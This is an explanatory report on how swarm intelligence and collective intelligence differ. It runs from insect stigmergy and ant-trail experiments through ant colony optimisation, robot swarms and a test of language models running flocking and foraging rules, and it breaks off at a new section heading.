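# Swarm intelligence and collective intelligence: how the two ideas differ, and which fits AI agents and human organisations

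## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Swarm intelligence is problem-solving by many members who act on local information with no one directing the whole. The usual example is an ant colony, whose foragers can settle on a short route to food although no single ant has compared the routes. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to judge, decide or solve problems better than its members would alone. People mostly use this term for human groups, such as a jury, a research team or the volunteers who write an online encyclopedia. In both literatures, an agent is any member of a group that senses and acts. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a task, and engineers who run many of them on one project have borrowed both terms to describe the resulting system.

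Some writers treat the terms as synonyms, some treat swarm intelligence as one kind of collective intelligence, and a few regard the two as opposites. They disagree partly because the terms come from different fields. Swarm intelligence came out of insect biology and robotics, where researchers asked how such simple creatures could build and forage so well together. Collective intelligence came out of psychology, media theory and management research, where researchers started with people who already knew a good deal and asked what a group could do with that knowledge.

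### Insect colonies without a ruler

Aristotle assumed that a ruler directed the bees, since rulers managed affairs in Greek states. The later word "queen" preserved the assumption, although the queen of an insect colony does little except lay eggs. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler wanted a better account. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a 1910 lecture published the following year, he argued that an ant colony is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that serve mainly to take in food, produce offspring and protect the system itself. A colony does all of this as a unit. It even regrows lost parts. If someone removes all the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough stored fat will rear another brood.

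That left the question of what keeps the insects in step. Wheeler described the colony as "a kind of communistic anarchy" and had no patience with the invisible rulers that other authors proposed, such as the "spirit of the hive" of the poet Maurice Maeterlinck, or the "entelechy" of the biologist Hans Driesch, a non-physical agency that supposedly steers living things. But Wheeler had no mechanism to put in their place, and in another text called the colony's organism-like character an "at present inexplicable emergent level". Emergence means that a whole has a property which none of its parts has. A traffic jam is an everyday case: the jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. As Wheeler's "inexplicable" concedes, the word labels such a property without explaining it. (Popular histories often trace the word "superorganism" to the 1911 text. Theraulaz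 and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, date Wheeler's first use of it to 1928.)

The French biologist Étienne Rabaud held the opposite view, that each insect in a colony behaves as if it were alone, and that the "collective" nest of a paper wasp is a set of individual jobs that happen to be side by side. This fitted what an observer sees when watching one insect, but it left the finished nest unexplained. Theraulaz and Bonabeau, who studied insect societies, call this problem the coordination paradox, because every insect seems to work on its own, yet the colony looks highly organised.

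In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who had watched termites rebuild damaged nests, proposed an explanation for how they coordinate their building. A particular shape in the mud prompts a termite to add to it, and the changed shape then prompts the next action, by the same termite or any other that comes past. Grassé named this stigmergy, from the Greek words for sting and work. He wrote that the work guides the worker, rather than the other way round. Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy* reproduces the original French.

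Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, which prompt the next action by the same member or another. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, states the principle for agents of any kind, not just insects, and stresses that they need no planning, control or direct contact to coordinate. For example, one person cuts across the corner of a lawn and flattens some grass, the next person sees a faint line and follows it, and after a few weeks there is a path that nobody planned.

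The termites' pillars show how a trace can turn into a structure. Workers carry pellets of soil that contain a pheromone, a chemical to which other members of the species respond. At first they drop the pellets at random. Once a heap reaches a critical size, its scent attracts more workers, whose pellets strengthen the scent. This is positive feedback, a process in which a choice becomes more likely the more often it has been made. Evaporation of the scent and competition between neighbouring heaps eventually limit it. Pillars can form only above a critical density of workers, because below it the scent fades before the next worker passes. Chance affects which early heaps grow, so the same workers with the same habits can end up with different layouts.

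Biologists call this self-organisation, meaning order in a group that arises from interactions among its members and not from a plan or a leader. Pedestrians do something similar in a crowded underpass. People who step in behind someone going their way bump into fewer people, and lanes soon form in each direction.

The termites' traces differ only in amount, with more scent making the same response more likely, but other traces differ in kind. A solitary Australian wasp of the genus *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and completing each stage is the stimulus for the next. In an experiment that Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount, a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel just after the wasp had finished the third stage. The wasp inspected the damage several times, then built a second complete funnel over the hole, because a round hole in mud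 is the stimulus that starts a funnel. Building this way also makes cooperation easy, because a wasp that cannot tell its own work from another's can continue a neighbour's nest at whatever stage it finds it.

Social paper wasps also build a regular comb by responding only to local conditions. They are about ten times as likely to add a cell at a site with three existing walls as at one with two (measured probabilities of 0.55 and 0.057). Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated wasps that followed these probabilities and got a round comb like those in nature. When the simulated wasps built at every suitable site they met, the comb came out lobed and ragged. The comb's shape therefore depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, and no wasp needs a representation of a round comb.

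### Robots and algorithms

The term "swarm intelligence" came from engineering. In 1989 Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang used it at a workshop in Tuscany for what they called cellular robotic systems. They modelled these systems on the cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state according to the states of its neighbours. They imagined simple robots in place of the cells.

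Beni later gave the term two definitions. In the intuitive one, a swarm is a set of biological or artificial agents that, without central control, carry out tasks that normally require some intelligence. They do so only collectively, somewhat at random, and "unknowingly". This definition excludes teams with a coordinator and tasks that one member could finish alone. The word "unknowingly" also excludes most human groups, since the members of a committee, for example, generally know that they are acting as a group and what they are there to decide.

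The strict version is much narrower. It requires that the moving units together be capable of universal computation (in principle, they could run any program an ordinary computer can), that they update in no fixed order, and that no unit can predict what the whole will compute. This definition is precise, but it is hard to see how a field biologist would establish that a termite colony meets it, and the wider literature has mostly used something closer to the intuitive version.

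*Swarm Intelligence*, the 1999 book by Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz, popularised the term and broadened its meaning. Dorigo, a computer scientist, had devised an algorithm in which simulated ants search for good routes through a network. According to the *Dictionnaire amoureux des fourmis*, his collaboration with Theraulaz led to several more insect-inspired programs, including one for sending large amounts of data over mobile telephone networks. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz found Beni and Wang's usage too restrictive. They defined swarm intelligence as any attempt to design algorithms or distributed problem-solving devices on the model of insect colonies and other animal societies, so the term now covered software that involved no robots. Read literally, this definition excludes ants, because it describes something engineers do. But the book also calls swarm intelligence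 "the emergent collective intelligence of groups of simple agents", which includes ants and uses the term collective intelligence.

### Groups of people who know different things

The ideas behind collective intelligence are older than the term. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter, and Francis Galton later examined how well a crowd at a fair guessed the weight of an ox. Both cases involve aggregation, which combines separate judgements into one by a fixed rule, such as an average or a vote. In a diving competition, for example, a formula turns the judges' marks into a score without any discussion.

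The psychologist David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests are still used in revised form, published "Concept of Collective Intelligence" in 1971. He defined individual intelligence as a global capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's environment. A crew handling an emergency would meet that standard as a group, but a crowd that merely moves together would not. The standard would also be hard for insects to meet, at least if acting purposefully means having a purpose in mind.

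The French philosopher Pierre Lévy made collective intelligence a goal for digital networks in his book *L'intelligence collective*, published in 1994 (Lévy, 2014, *The Philosophical Concept of Algorithmic Intelligence*). Fewer than one person in a hundred was online at the time, and the book proposed that the best use of these networks would be to enhance the intelligence of groups. Lévy defined collective intelligence as a "universally distributed intelligence" that people keep improving and coordinate in real time, so that the group makes real use of its members' skills. He stressed what each person can contribute. In a foreword to the Spanish edition, Alberto Pellegrini Filho of the Pan American Health Organization puts the underlying idea more simply: nobody knows everything and everybody knows something.

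By Lévy's definition, a firm or school that ignores what its people can do falls short of collective intelligence, however clever they are. Lévy denied that collective intelligence merges individuals into an "indistinguishable magma" and described a process in which their differences grow. The definition also fits poorly with aggregation. Lévy (2004), in *Inteligencia colectiva*, the Spanish edition, calls the ordinary politics of yes or no and left or right a "thermodynamic" democracy, because it reduces a great variety of ideas to quantities at two poles and ends in a lukewarm average. Lévy proposes instead a computer-assisted direct democracy that rests on the self-organisation of intelligent groups and gives minorities room to experiment. Many later authors take the poll or the averaged guess as the model case of collective intelligence, but both are close to what Lévy wanted to get away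 from.

Thomas Malone, a management researcher, founded the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence in 2006. Its guiding question was how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before. In *Harnessing Crowds* (2009), Malone, Robert Laubacher and Chrysanthos Dellarocas defined collective intelligence as "groups of individuals doing things collectively that seem intelligent". This definition is broad enough to include families, armies, companies, Wikipedia and ants. It doesn't require the group to outdo its members, and the word "seem" means that whether a group qualifies depends on the observer's judgement.

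In *Collective intelligence as a public good*, Leonard and Levin (2022), an engineer and an ecologist at Princeton, propose a measurable definition of collective intelligence. It is the group's performance minus what the individuals could achieve on their own, after accounting for the use of resources such as attention and energy. Sometimes the difference is all or nothing, as when several animals move an object that none could carry alone. More often it is a matter of degree, such as how frequently a group identifies a threat correctly. The measure applies to fish schools, robot teams and networks with a central controller. It excludes groups that do no better than their members would have done separately, however busy or harmonious they are. This report's working definition of collective intelligence uses the same comparison, since without it any group that gets something done would count.

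Leonard and Levin also describe a case that links aggregation to self-organisation. Suppose many sensors take noisy readings of the same changing signal. A central computer that pools all the readings will estimate the signal better than any single sensor. Each sensor can estimate the signal just as well without the central computer if it repeatedly averages its estimate with those of a few neighbours, the exchanges are frequent enough, and a chain of links connects every pair of sensors. The group then combines its estimates by a fixed rule, using only local contacts.

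### How the terms relate

The most common view is that swarm intelligence is one form of collective intelligence, the form found in groups of simple members with no one in charge. The 1999 book's phrase "emergent collective intelligence" implies this. Leonard and Levin use the broader term for flocks, fish schools and robots. Theraulaz, who helped make the narrower term famous, also applies the broader one to insects, fish, birds and hoofed animals in *L'intelligence collective des sociétés animales* (2020).

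Biologists have also widened the term "swarm intelligence" to include people. Jens Krause, Graeme Ruxton and Stefan Krause (2010), in *Swarm Intelligence in Animals and Humans*, define it as two or more individuals gathering information at least partly independently and combining it through social interaction to solve a cognitive problem in a way that isolated individuals could not. The definition excludes animals that only move together or pool their strength. It does not require members to be simple or unaware of what the group is doing, so a panel of doctors who compare notes on a diagnosis would qualify. This makes it easy to compare species, but readers can no longer infer from the word "swarm" how the group works.

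Lévy (2003), by contrast, "radically distinguishes" human collective intelligence from that of other animal societies, with language as the dividing line. Language makes possible what Lévy calls ecosystems of ideas, in which ideas combine, die out and diversify, and which drive a society's cultural evolution. Ants fall short of this line because they exchange signals and leave traces but have no ideas for other ants to refine or reject.

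Some of this resistance comes from a political worry. Comparisons between human and insect societies have often been prescriptive. The entomologist Karl Escherich thought that animal societies were ahead of ours, a view Grassé discusses in *La termitière totalitaire*, whose title identifies the danger as totalitarianism. A modern preface to that text says hive metaphors are central to the hopes people place in the internet, Wikipedia and Google, and warns that the new biological reductionism could lead to the same end as the old.

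Lévy's position is less absolute than the 2003 wording suggests. Elsewhere Lévy describes human collective intelligence as a new symbolic layer, stronger than the animal kind, which writing, printing and electronic media have each extended. This implies that the human kind builds on something that was already there. Looking back on the 1994 book in Intlekt's *artificial intelligence at the service of collective intelligence* (2023), Lévy describes the kind of collective intelligence meant there as emerging and "bottom-up", terms that could also apply to termites. Lévy's contrast therefore holds for how members communicate, but much less for whether they lack a commander. People also still use traces even though they can talk. Programmers, for example, often pick up a task from the state in which someone else left the code.

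By 2007 the term appeared in the titles of four books and two series of conference proceedings, and it had its own journal. Beni complained that its meaning had broadened until people often took it to cover almost any type of collective behaviour, and that its popular appeal had brought it into contexts with little scientific or technical content. The complaint has some merit, because a term that covers termites, juries and stock markets doesn't help predict which of them will fail, or how. But Beni's remedy, defining the term by universal computation, would exclude much of what the field studies.

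The two terms can be read as describing different things about a group. Swarm intelligence describes how the group works, with many members acting on local information and no one directing them. Collective intelligence describes how well the group does compared with its members. Honeybees choosing a nest site can qualify on both counts. A jury whose foreman draws out what each juror noticed may show collective intelligence while working very little like a swarm. Drivers who follow one another off a blocked motorway onto the same narrow lane are coordinating like a swarm, through local cues and positive feedback, but every one of them might have got home sooner by ignoring the rest. On this reading, neither term includes the other, and a group may fit one, both or neither.

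### Four questions to ask of a group

1. What does a member know of the group's task? A termite knows nothing of the nest beyond the patch in front of it, whereas a juror knows the charge and the possible verdicts. Many cases lie somewhere between, like an employee who understands one department and has a vague picture of the firm.

2. Does information pass as local signals and traces, or as statements with reasons? A deposit of scent can be strong or weak, but no termite can object to it. When someone says "this route is shorter, I measured it", a listener can ask how. That gives a group a way to correct a mistake before it spreads, though only if somebody does ask.

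3. Does the advantage come from numbers and feedback, or from differing knowledge? Termite workers that carry pellets are more or less interchangeable, and what decides whether a pillar rises is how many of them there are. In Lévy's groups a newcomer helps by knowing something the others do not. Averaged guesses draw on both sources, since they need many guessers, and guessers who do not all make the same mistake.

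4. Who can change the goal and the rules? For insects the answer is natural selection, over a great many generations, and for a robot swarm it is normally the designer. The members of a human group can sometimes decide that they have been solving the wrong problem, or that their way of deciding is a bad one. How many of them have that power varies widely, from a single manager to everyone who turns up.

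## Ants choosing the shorter path

In the standard demonstration of swarm intelligence, Argentine ants had to cross a bridge between their nest and food (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989, *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*). The bridge forked into two branches that rejoined before the food, so each ant had to pick a branch on the way out and again on the way home.

*Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) describes two sets of runs in which one branch was twice as long as the other. In 14 runs, both branches were open from the start, and the colony settled on the short one in most of them. In the other 18 runs, only the long branch was open for the first half hour, and the colonies kept to it after the short one opened.

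In 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues reported a version with two branches of equal length. Traffic was about even at first, but before long most of the ants were using the same branch. The mathematics magazine Plus compares the start of this process to tossing a fair coin a few times, which seldom gives exactly half heads. One branch gets slightly more ants by luck, so it has slightly more scent, which draws more ants. The ants will therefore converge on one branch whether or not it is shorter, and a difference in length only makes them more likely to converge on the shorter one.

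### The choice rule

Deneubourg and colleagues described the ants' behaviour with a short formula. Let A and B be the numbers of ants that have already passed along each branch. The chance that the next ant takes branch A is

(k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

The constant k stands for the appeal of a branch with no scent on it. When k is large, many ants must pass before the scent has much effect. The exponent n sets how sharply the ants respond to a difference in scent between the branches. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for n fitted the observed traffic well. The formula gives early and recent passages equal weight, which assumes that hardly any scent evaporates during the experiment.

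On a fresh bridge, A and B are both zero, so the chance of an ant taking branch A is 50%. If the first ten ants all take branch A, the next ant's chance of taking it is 30² / (30² + 20²), or 900 / 1,300, which is 69%. Once 100 ants have used A and 20 have used B, the chance is 120² / (120² + 40²), or 14,400 / 16,000, which is 90%. Branch A has carried 83% of the traffic so far and is expected to carry 90% of what comes next, so its share keeps growing.

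The growth depends on n. If n were 1, the same 100 passages to 20 would give the next ant only a 75% chance of following the majority, which is less than the majority's share so far. Early luck would still affect the split, but on two equal branches it would usually end up between 35% and 65%, so the colony would not settle on one branch. With n at 2, nearly all the traffic ends up on one branch.

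### Why the short branch gets ahead

The short branch builds up scent faster because ants that take it come back sooner, and no ant has to measure either branch. Suppose the short branch takes one minute to cross and the long one two, and fifty ants set out along each at the same time. After a minute, the ants on the short branch have reached the food and turn for home. At the fork on that side they find scent only on the short branch, since the other ants are still halfway along the long one, so they tend to go back the way they came. If they all do, after two minutes the short branch has had 100 passages and the long one 50. By the formula, the next ant to leave the nest has a 75% chance of taking the short branch.

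This relies on the ants marking the trail in both directions. If they laid scent only on the way out, an ant leaving the nest would find both branches equally marked, because equal numbers had set off along each. *Spatial Organisation in the Argentine Ant Iridomyrmex humilis Mayr* (Aron and Pasteels, 1989), which uses an older name for the species, reports that Argentine ants mark both ways and that returning ants lay longer and more frequent marks. The formula treats all passages alike, so it understates the influence of the first ants to return.

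Even when both branches are open from the start, a colony is likely, but not certain, to choose the shorter one. Bonabeau and colleagues point out that a colony occasionally gets stuck on the long branch because ants happened to mark it first.

### When the colony gets stuck

The same formula explains the results of the 18 runs in which the short branch opened late. Suppose 200 ants have crossed the long branch by the time the short one opens. The chance that the next ant chooses the short branch is 20² / (20² + 220²), or less than 1%. An ant that does choose it leaves a little scent there, but in the meantime a hundred others have added theirs to the long branch.

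A lone ant on an unmarked bridge would take the short branch half the time. When both branches open together, the colony takes the short one well over half the time, and so meets the test for collective intelligence. But the colony does much worse than a lone ant if the short branch opens late. The ants and the rule they follow are the same in both cases, and only the timing differs.

Evaporation could help the colony switch to a new trail, because the old one would fade unless ants kept renewing it, and the new one would need less scent to compete. The scent of Argentine ants does evaporate, but too slowly to allow a switch, according to Bonabeau and colleagues. Honeybees choosing a nest face a similar danger, but their support for a site fades faster. If the ants' scent were short-lived, though, a small colony might be unable to keep up a trail to distant food.

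Army ants can get into worse trouble because their workers are almost blind and follow the scent of those ahead. If the head of a column meets its own trail, the ants can end up walking in a circle. Each lap adds scent to the circle and makes it harder to leave. Biologists call this an ant mill, and the ants in it may walk until they die. *Swarm Intelligence*, a set of conference slides (Bonabeau, 2003), describes a mill that the naturalist William Beebe saw in Guyana and wrote about in 1921. It was 1,200 feet around, and a circuit took an ant about two and a half hours. The mill lasted two days, while dead ants piled up along the route. Then a few workers strayed from the trail, others followed them, and the survivors marched off into the forest.

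Positive feedback explains both the mill and the short cut. Trail scent shows how many ants have passed, which is usually a fair guide to where the food is, because ants that find food mark the trail again on their way back. In a mill, many ants pass but there is no food, and an ant can't tell this from the scent. Beebe's ants escaped because some workers followed the trail badly. A colony whose members all followed trails perfectly would find it hard to leave any bad route, so some sloppiness in individual ants helps the group.

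### From ants to an algorithm

Dorigo's ant colony optimisation algorithm, which dates from 1991, uses simulated ants and is meant for problems with too many possible answers to check one by one. Its usual test is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. With four cities there are only three different tours, but with twenty there are about 60 million billion.

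Each simulated ant builds a complete tour, one city at a time. Every link between two cities has a length d and an amount of artificial pheromone τ (the Greek letter tau), which starts out the same everywhere. An ant chooses its next link with a chance of

τ^α × (1/d)^β / (the sum of τ^α × (1/d)^β over all links to cities it has not yet visited)

The exponents α and β set how much weight the ants give to pheromone and to distance. If α is zero, the ants ignore pheromone and favour nearby cities. If β is zero, they follow pheromone alone, as real ants do, but the algorithm performs worse.

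When all the ants have finished, each one deposits Q / L on every link of its tour, where L is the tour's total length and Q is a constant. A shorter tour therefore earns more pheromone per link. In the same step the old pheromone partly evaporates:

new τ = (1 − ρ) × old τ + the deposits of all ants that used the link

Here ρ (rho) is the share that evaporates in each round. Bonabeau and colleagues give typical settings of 1 for α, 5 for β and 0.5 for ρ, with as many ants as cities.

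In this example, four cities, A, B, C and D, sit in order at the corners of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 and diagonals of 5. The shortest tour follows the edge and is 14 long. The other two use both diagonals and are 16 and 18 long. To keep the sums easy, only two ants start at A, α and β are both 1, ρ is 0.5, the starting pheromone is 10 and Q is 126.

In round one, every link has the same amount of pheromone, so only distance affects an ant's choice. An ant at A has a 43% chance of going to B, a 32% chance of going to D and a 26% chance of going to C, across the diagonal. Its chance of taking the shortest tour is 44%. Suppose one ant takes the shortest tour, around the edge, and the other takes the longest, A–C–B–D–A. Half the old pheromone evaporates, which leaves 5 on every link. The first ant adds 126 / 14 = 9 to each link it used, and the second adds 126 / 18 = 7 to each of its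 links.

In round two the sides have slightly more pheromone than the diagonals, so an ant's chance of finding the shortest tour is now 54%. If both ants find it, each adds 9 to the pheromone on all four sides, while the diagonals lose half of theirs.

| | Length | At the start | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides AB and CD | 3 | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| Sides BC and DA | 4 | 10 | 21 | 28.5 |
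| Diagonals AC and BD | 5 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Chance that an ant's next tour is the shortest | | 44% | 54% | 80% |

Luck matters here too. If both ants had taken the worst tour in round one, the chance of finding the best one in round two would have dropped from 44% to 23%. But the algorithm has two protections that the Argentine ants lack. Programmers made its pheromone evaporate much faster than is biologically plausible. The amount deposited also depends on how good the whole tour was, so a popular but poor route receives less pheromone each time than a good one.

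The simulated ants also have information that a real ant lacks. Each has a record of the cities it has visited, the distance to the next one and, at the end, the length of the whole tour. The program updates the pheromone only after every ant has finished. The ants still meet the usual description of a swarm, since no ant compares the tours or directs the others, but the programmer has decided what counts as a good tour and built that into the deposits. Researchers have since given similar foraging rules to language models.

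In its simplest form, the algorithm does badly on large problems. Programmers improved it by giving extra pheromone to the best tour so far and by testing small changes to each solution, such as swapping two cities. By 2000, this version could compete with the best general methods for the travelling salesman problem, and a version for vehicle routing was helping to direct petrol trucks in Italian-speaking Switzerland. It still did worse than other methods on problems generated uniformly at random. The algorithm works by finding pieces that many good solutions share, and a random problem may have no such pieces.

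A related method sends small ant-like programs through a communications network. Each program strengthens the entries that direct traffic along its route, and does so more after a quick trip than after one slowed by congestion. In a simulated network under heavy load, a version called AntNet carried as much traffic as the best rival methods with much shorter delays. The network also keeps weak traces of alternative routes, which are useful when a link fails. An ant colony stuck on the long branch has too little trace of the alternative to switch.

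### Cargo routing at Southwest Airlines

Eric Bonabeau and the consultant Christopher Meyer presented swarm intelligence to managers in a 2001 *Harvard Business Review* article. According to Howry's (2003) summary, they attribute the success of social insects to flexibility, robustness and self-organisation, and self-organisation is the hardest of the three for a company run from the top down to accept. One of their examples, cargo routing at Southwest Airlines, had less to do with ants than its familiar retelling as a business lesson from ants suggests.

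*Complexity's Business Model* (Wakefield, 2001) gives the fuller account. Bottlenecks in Southwest's cargo operation were delaying flights, and the airline hired the Bios Group, a consultancy founded by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Bios built an agent-based model of the operation, with a separate software agent for every freight forwarder, ramp worker, aircraft and package. Modellers run such simulations to see what the agents' interactions produce.

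The model showed that handlers were unloading and storing many packages for no good reason. They put each package on the most direct flight and ignored where the plane it was already on would end up. Suppose a parcel for Chicago lands in Phoenix on a plane that will make two more stops and then fly to Chicago. A handler would take it off, perhaps store it overnight, and load it onto a direct flight. This is sensible for one parcel, but when everyone did it, the busiest stations clogged up. Bios proposed a "same plane" rule, which keeps the parcel on board for the longer route. Transfers fell by roughly 70% at the six busiest cargo stations, which saved millions in wages and storage. Bonabeau later put the improvement at 71% and the saving at $10 million a year or more. Rothfeder (2003), in *Expert Voice*, reports that Bonabeau had worked at Bios before founding another modelling company,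 so he had an interest in such results.

Unlike ants laying a pheromone trail, the handlers did not leave marks that made the next handler more likely to do the same, and no route became dominant through repeated use. Bonabeau's slides list the case under "simple rules", separately from the methods based on foraging ants.

Southwest's managers wanted fewer delays and lower costs, and they paid consultants to find a way. The handlers were arguably a swarm before Bios arrived, since each acted on what was in front of them and the logjam was the unplanned result. They arguably remained one afterwards, still dealing with parcels one at a time but with a better rule. However, the handlers did not find that rule themselves. The consultants found it by looking at the whole network, and the airline then changed what the handlers did. In an ant colony, by contrast, the ants' own traffic leads the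 colony to the short branch. Even in the simulation, the handlers only reproduced the jam, and people worked out how to clear it. So although swarm intelligence describes how the cargo moved well, it is a poor description of how the airline solved its problem.

It helped that a handler's choices were easy to program. Bonabeau told Rothfeder that such models work best when each member's behaviour can be described simply, as with supermarket shoppers, whose behaviour 10 or 15 variables might capture. Herbert Simon, the Nobel laureate in economics, complained to Wakefield that most of the models ignored how people make decisions. People in a narrow job may behave predictably enough to simulate but still know things the model leaves out. A handler could have told a manager, for example, that the same-plane rule was bad for a crate of live lobsters.

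Warehouse workers are a better example of employees who form a swarm. Harvester ants in southern Spain carry seeds home in a relay of up to six workers. The smallest ant picks up a seed and walks until it meets a larger ant, which takes the seed while the first goes back for another. Revco, an American drugstore chain, adopted a similar system for the people who collected orders in its national distribution centre. Each had previously worked in a fixed zone. Under the new rule, a worker kept filling an order until the next person down the line took it over, then walked back up the line to take over someone else's. Slow workers no longer held up fast ones, because the handover point moved with their speeds, and throughput rose by 34%. Managers didn't have to set the handover points, since workers handed over orders wherever they met. They still decided how to order fast and slow workers along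 the line, which Howry says companies have used computer simulations to work out.

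## Machines that follow only local rules

In the 1980s, an animator who wanted a flock of birds on screen could script every bird's path, but this was tedious, and changing the flock's course meant changing every path. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, proposed programming the behaviour of one bird and copying it. Each simulated bird, or "boid", responds only to its near neighbours and follows three rules, in order of priority: avoid colliding with them, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them. A boid that is about to hit a neighbour therefore turns away, even if that takes it further from the flock.

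The boids form a flock even though none of their rules refers to one. Reynolds admitted that success was hard to measure objectively and relied partly on viewers recognising a flock when they saw the animation. An animator can change the rules but cannot steer the flock directly, and Reynolds complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own".

Natural flocks don't seem to have a maximum size. Herring migrate in schools up to 17 miles long, which would be impossible if each fish had to keep track of all the others. Reynolds inferred that an animal does about the same amount of work however large its group is. But the 1987 program compared every boid with every other to find out which were close, so doubling the flock quadrupled the computer's work.

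The boids coordinate like a swarm, but they have no food to find or predator to escape, so the flock has no task it could do better than a single boid. Robots that have to build something are a harder test.

### A thousand robots with a picture

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard had 1,024 robots arrange themselves into shapes, including a star. According to *A Swarm of a Thousand Cooperative, Self-Organising Robots* (Yong, 2014), the robots, called Kilobots, are about an inch wide and cost $20 each. They use vibrating motors to slide along, like a phone vibrating across a table. A Kilobot can't sense where it is or which way it is facing. It can exchange infrared signals with robots up to 10 centimetres away and judge their distance from the signals' brightness, but it can't tell which direction the signals come from.

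All the robots ran the same program, which included a picture of the finished shape. The researchers packed them together and placed four specially programmed "seed" robots beside the pack to mark where the shape should begin. The rest of the procedure used only local signals:

1. The robots number themselves outwards from a seed. The seed is 0, robots that detect it are 1, robots that detect a 1 but not a 0 are 2, and so on. By comparing numbers with its neighbours, a robot can work out whether it is on the outer edge of the pack.
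2. Robots on the edge set off at random moments, so that they do not all move at once, and follow the edge of the group until they reach the seeds.
3. When a moving robot can measure its distance to three stationary robots that have coordinates and are not in a straight line, it calculates its own coordinates and compares them with the picture.
4. Once inside the shape, it keeps moving until it is about to leave again or is next to a stationary robot with the same number as its own. Then it stops for good, and later arrivals can use it as a reference point.

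The shape grew in layers over about 12 hours, without human help. It came out slightly warped because one robot's position error affected the robots that used it as a reference. Slow robots caused traffic jams. Moving robots sometimes knocked into stationary ones and left sharp corners in the pack, which led to more collisions in a harmful positive feedback loop. When about 100 robots built the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time but the robots packed together differently.

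Rubenstein told Yong that with a thousand robots, "even rare things can happen very frequently". Each motor seldom fails, but at least one in the group will fail during a 12-hour run. A Kilobot has no sensor that shows when it is stuck, but it can detect a problem from its distances to its neighbours. It can then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it.

People chose the star, and every Kilobot carried a picture of the whole shape. Only the arrangement of robots inside the outline was self-organised. A paper wasp, by contrast, can help build a round comb without any representation of one. Rubenstein wanted to build robots that would form a bridge when they reached water, as fire ants do, without a picture of a bridge, but said roboticists did not know how to do that.

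Some newer robots follow rules that don't specify a finished shape. Harvard's engineering school describes a 2026 study led by L. Mahadevan in which ant-like robots build and excavate with no central control. According to Electronics360, an engineering news site, the robots follow a gradient of light, move material, and put it down when the signal reaches a threshold. The light serves the same purpose as the termites' scent. The researchers can switch the robots from construction to demolition by changing how strongly they cooperate and how readily they deposit material, so people still choose between building and digging.

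Other robots don't need to exchange signals. *SCIoI's David Mezey's work on the front page*, from Science of Intelligence, reports more than 30 hours of tests in which robots moved as a flock using only their cameras. Each camera covered 175 degrees, so the robots had large blind spots, and the flock sometimes broke up and had to recover. The robots do not depend on a radio link or central computer whose failure could stop the whole group.

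Larger swarms do not always work better. Que, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *SPACE* that adding robots to a swarm exploring an unknown place eventually stops helping, because the robots get in one another's way in dense traffic and at doorways, a bottleneck that herring schooling in open water do not face.

### Giving the rules to a language model

All these machines run short programs written for the purpose. A language model can also follow a rule written in ordinary English. OpenAI gave the name Swarm to an experimental toolkit for building systems of several AI agents. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) tested whether the name fitted by using the toolkit to run Reynolds's flocking rules and the ant colony optimisation algorithm, and compared each version with an ordinary program that did the same job.

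The flock had three boids, which moved for five steps in each of 30 trials. At every step, the researchers sent the model three prompts per boid, one for each rule, for a total of 1,350 prompts. Each prompt gave the boid's position and velocity, described the other boids, and asked for a small change of course, for example to avoid "getting too close" to any boid within a certain radius. The model replied with two numbers, and ordinary code combined the three replies into a movement.

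The ordinary program was better at keeping the boids together and preventing crowding, so it scored higher overall. The language model's results also varied more between trials. The ordinary program finished all 30 trials in 3.53 seconds, while the language-model version took 1,054 seconds, about 300 times as long. Each prompt took roughly 0.8 seconds. At that rate, a flock of 1,000 boids would need 39 minutes to take one step if the prompts ran one after another. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

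The ant test seemed to go better. The simulated ants chose between a short path and a long one 18 times in each of 30 trials. The table gives the share of choices that went to the short path.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Time for all 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 61.1% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 10 seconds |
| Language model | 52.2% | 86.7% | 100% | 1,618 seconds |

However, the researchers had written the schedule into the prompt and told the model which phase the trial was in. In the early phase it was to explore, choosing each path about half the time, and in the late phase it was to pick the path with the better ratio of pheromone to distance. With an earlier prompt that lacked this schedule, the model did not explore at all and scored well below the ordinary program on what the researchers called learning efficiency. That measure rewards exploring first and exploiting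 later, which is the behaviour the researchers requested in the final prompt. A few lines of code that picked at random at first and then took the shorter path would have produced much the same pattern. The ordinary program had no such schedule and reached about 98% when it ran for 200 rounds. Even 500 rounds added only a fraction of a second to its total time.

Each language-model agent stood for a rule rather than an ant, as Rahman and colleagues point out. One chose the path, another updated the pheromone and a third made it evaporate, which ants don't do in nature. They argue that the system is still decentralised, because each agent handles its own prompt and keeps no memory between calls. But the agent that updated the pheromone received the levels on both paths and returned new ones for both, which is more like keeping records for the whole colony than walking along a trail. The experiment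 shows that a language model can carry out the steps of a swarm algorithm, though slowly, if someone has worked them out beforehand. It provides little evidence of what many language models would do if each were a member of a swarm.

### A thousand agents that agree

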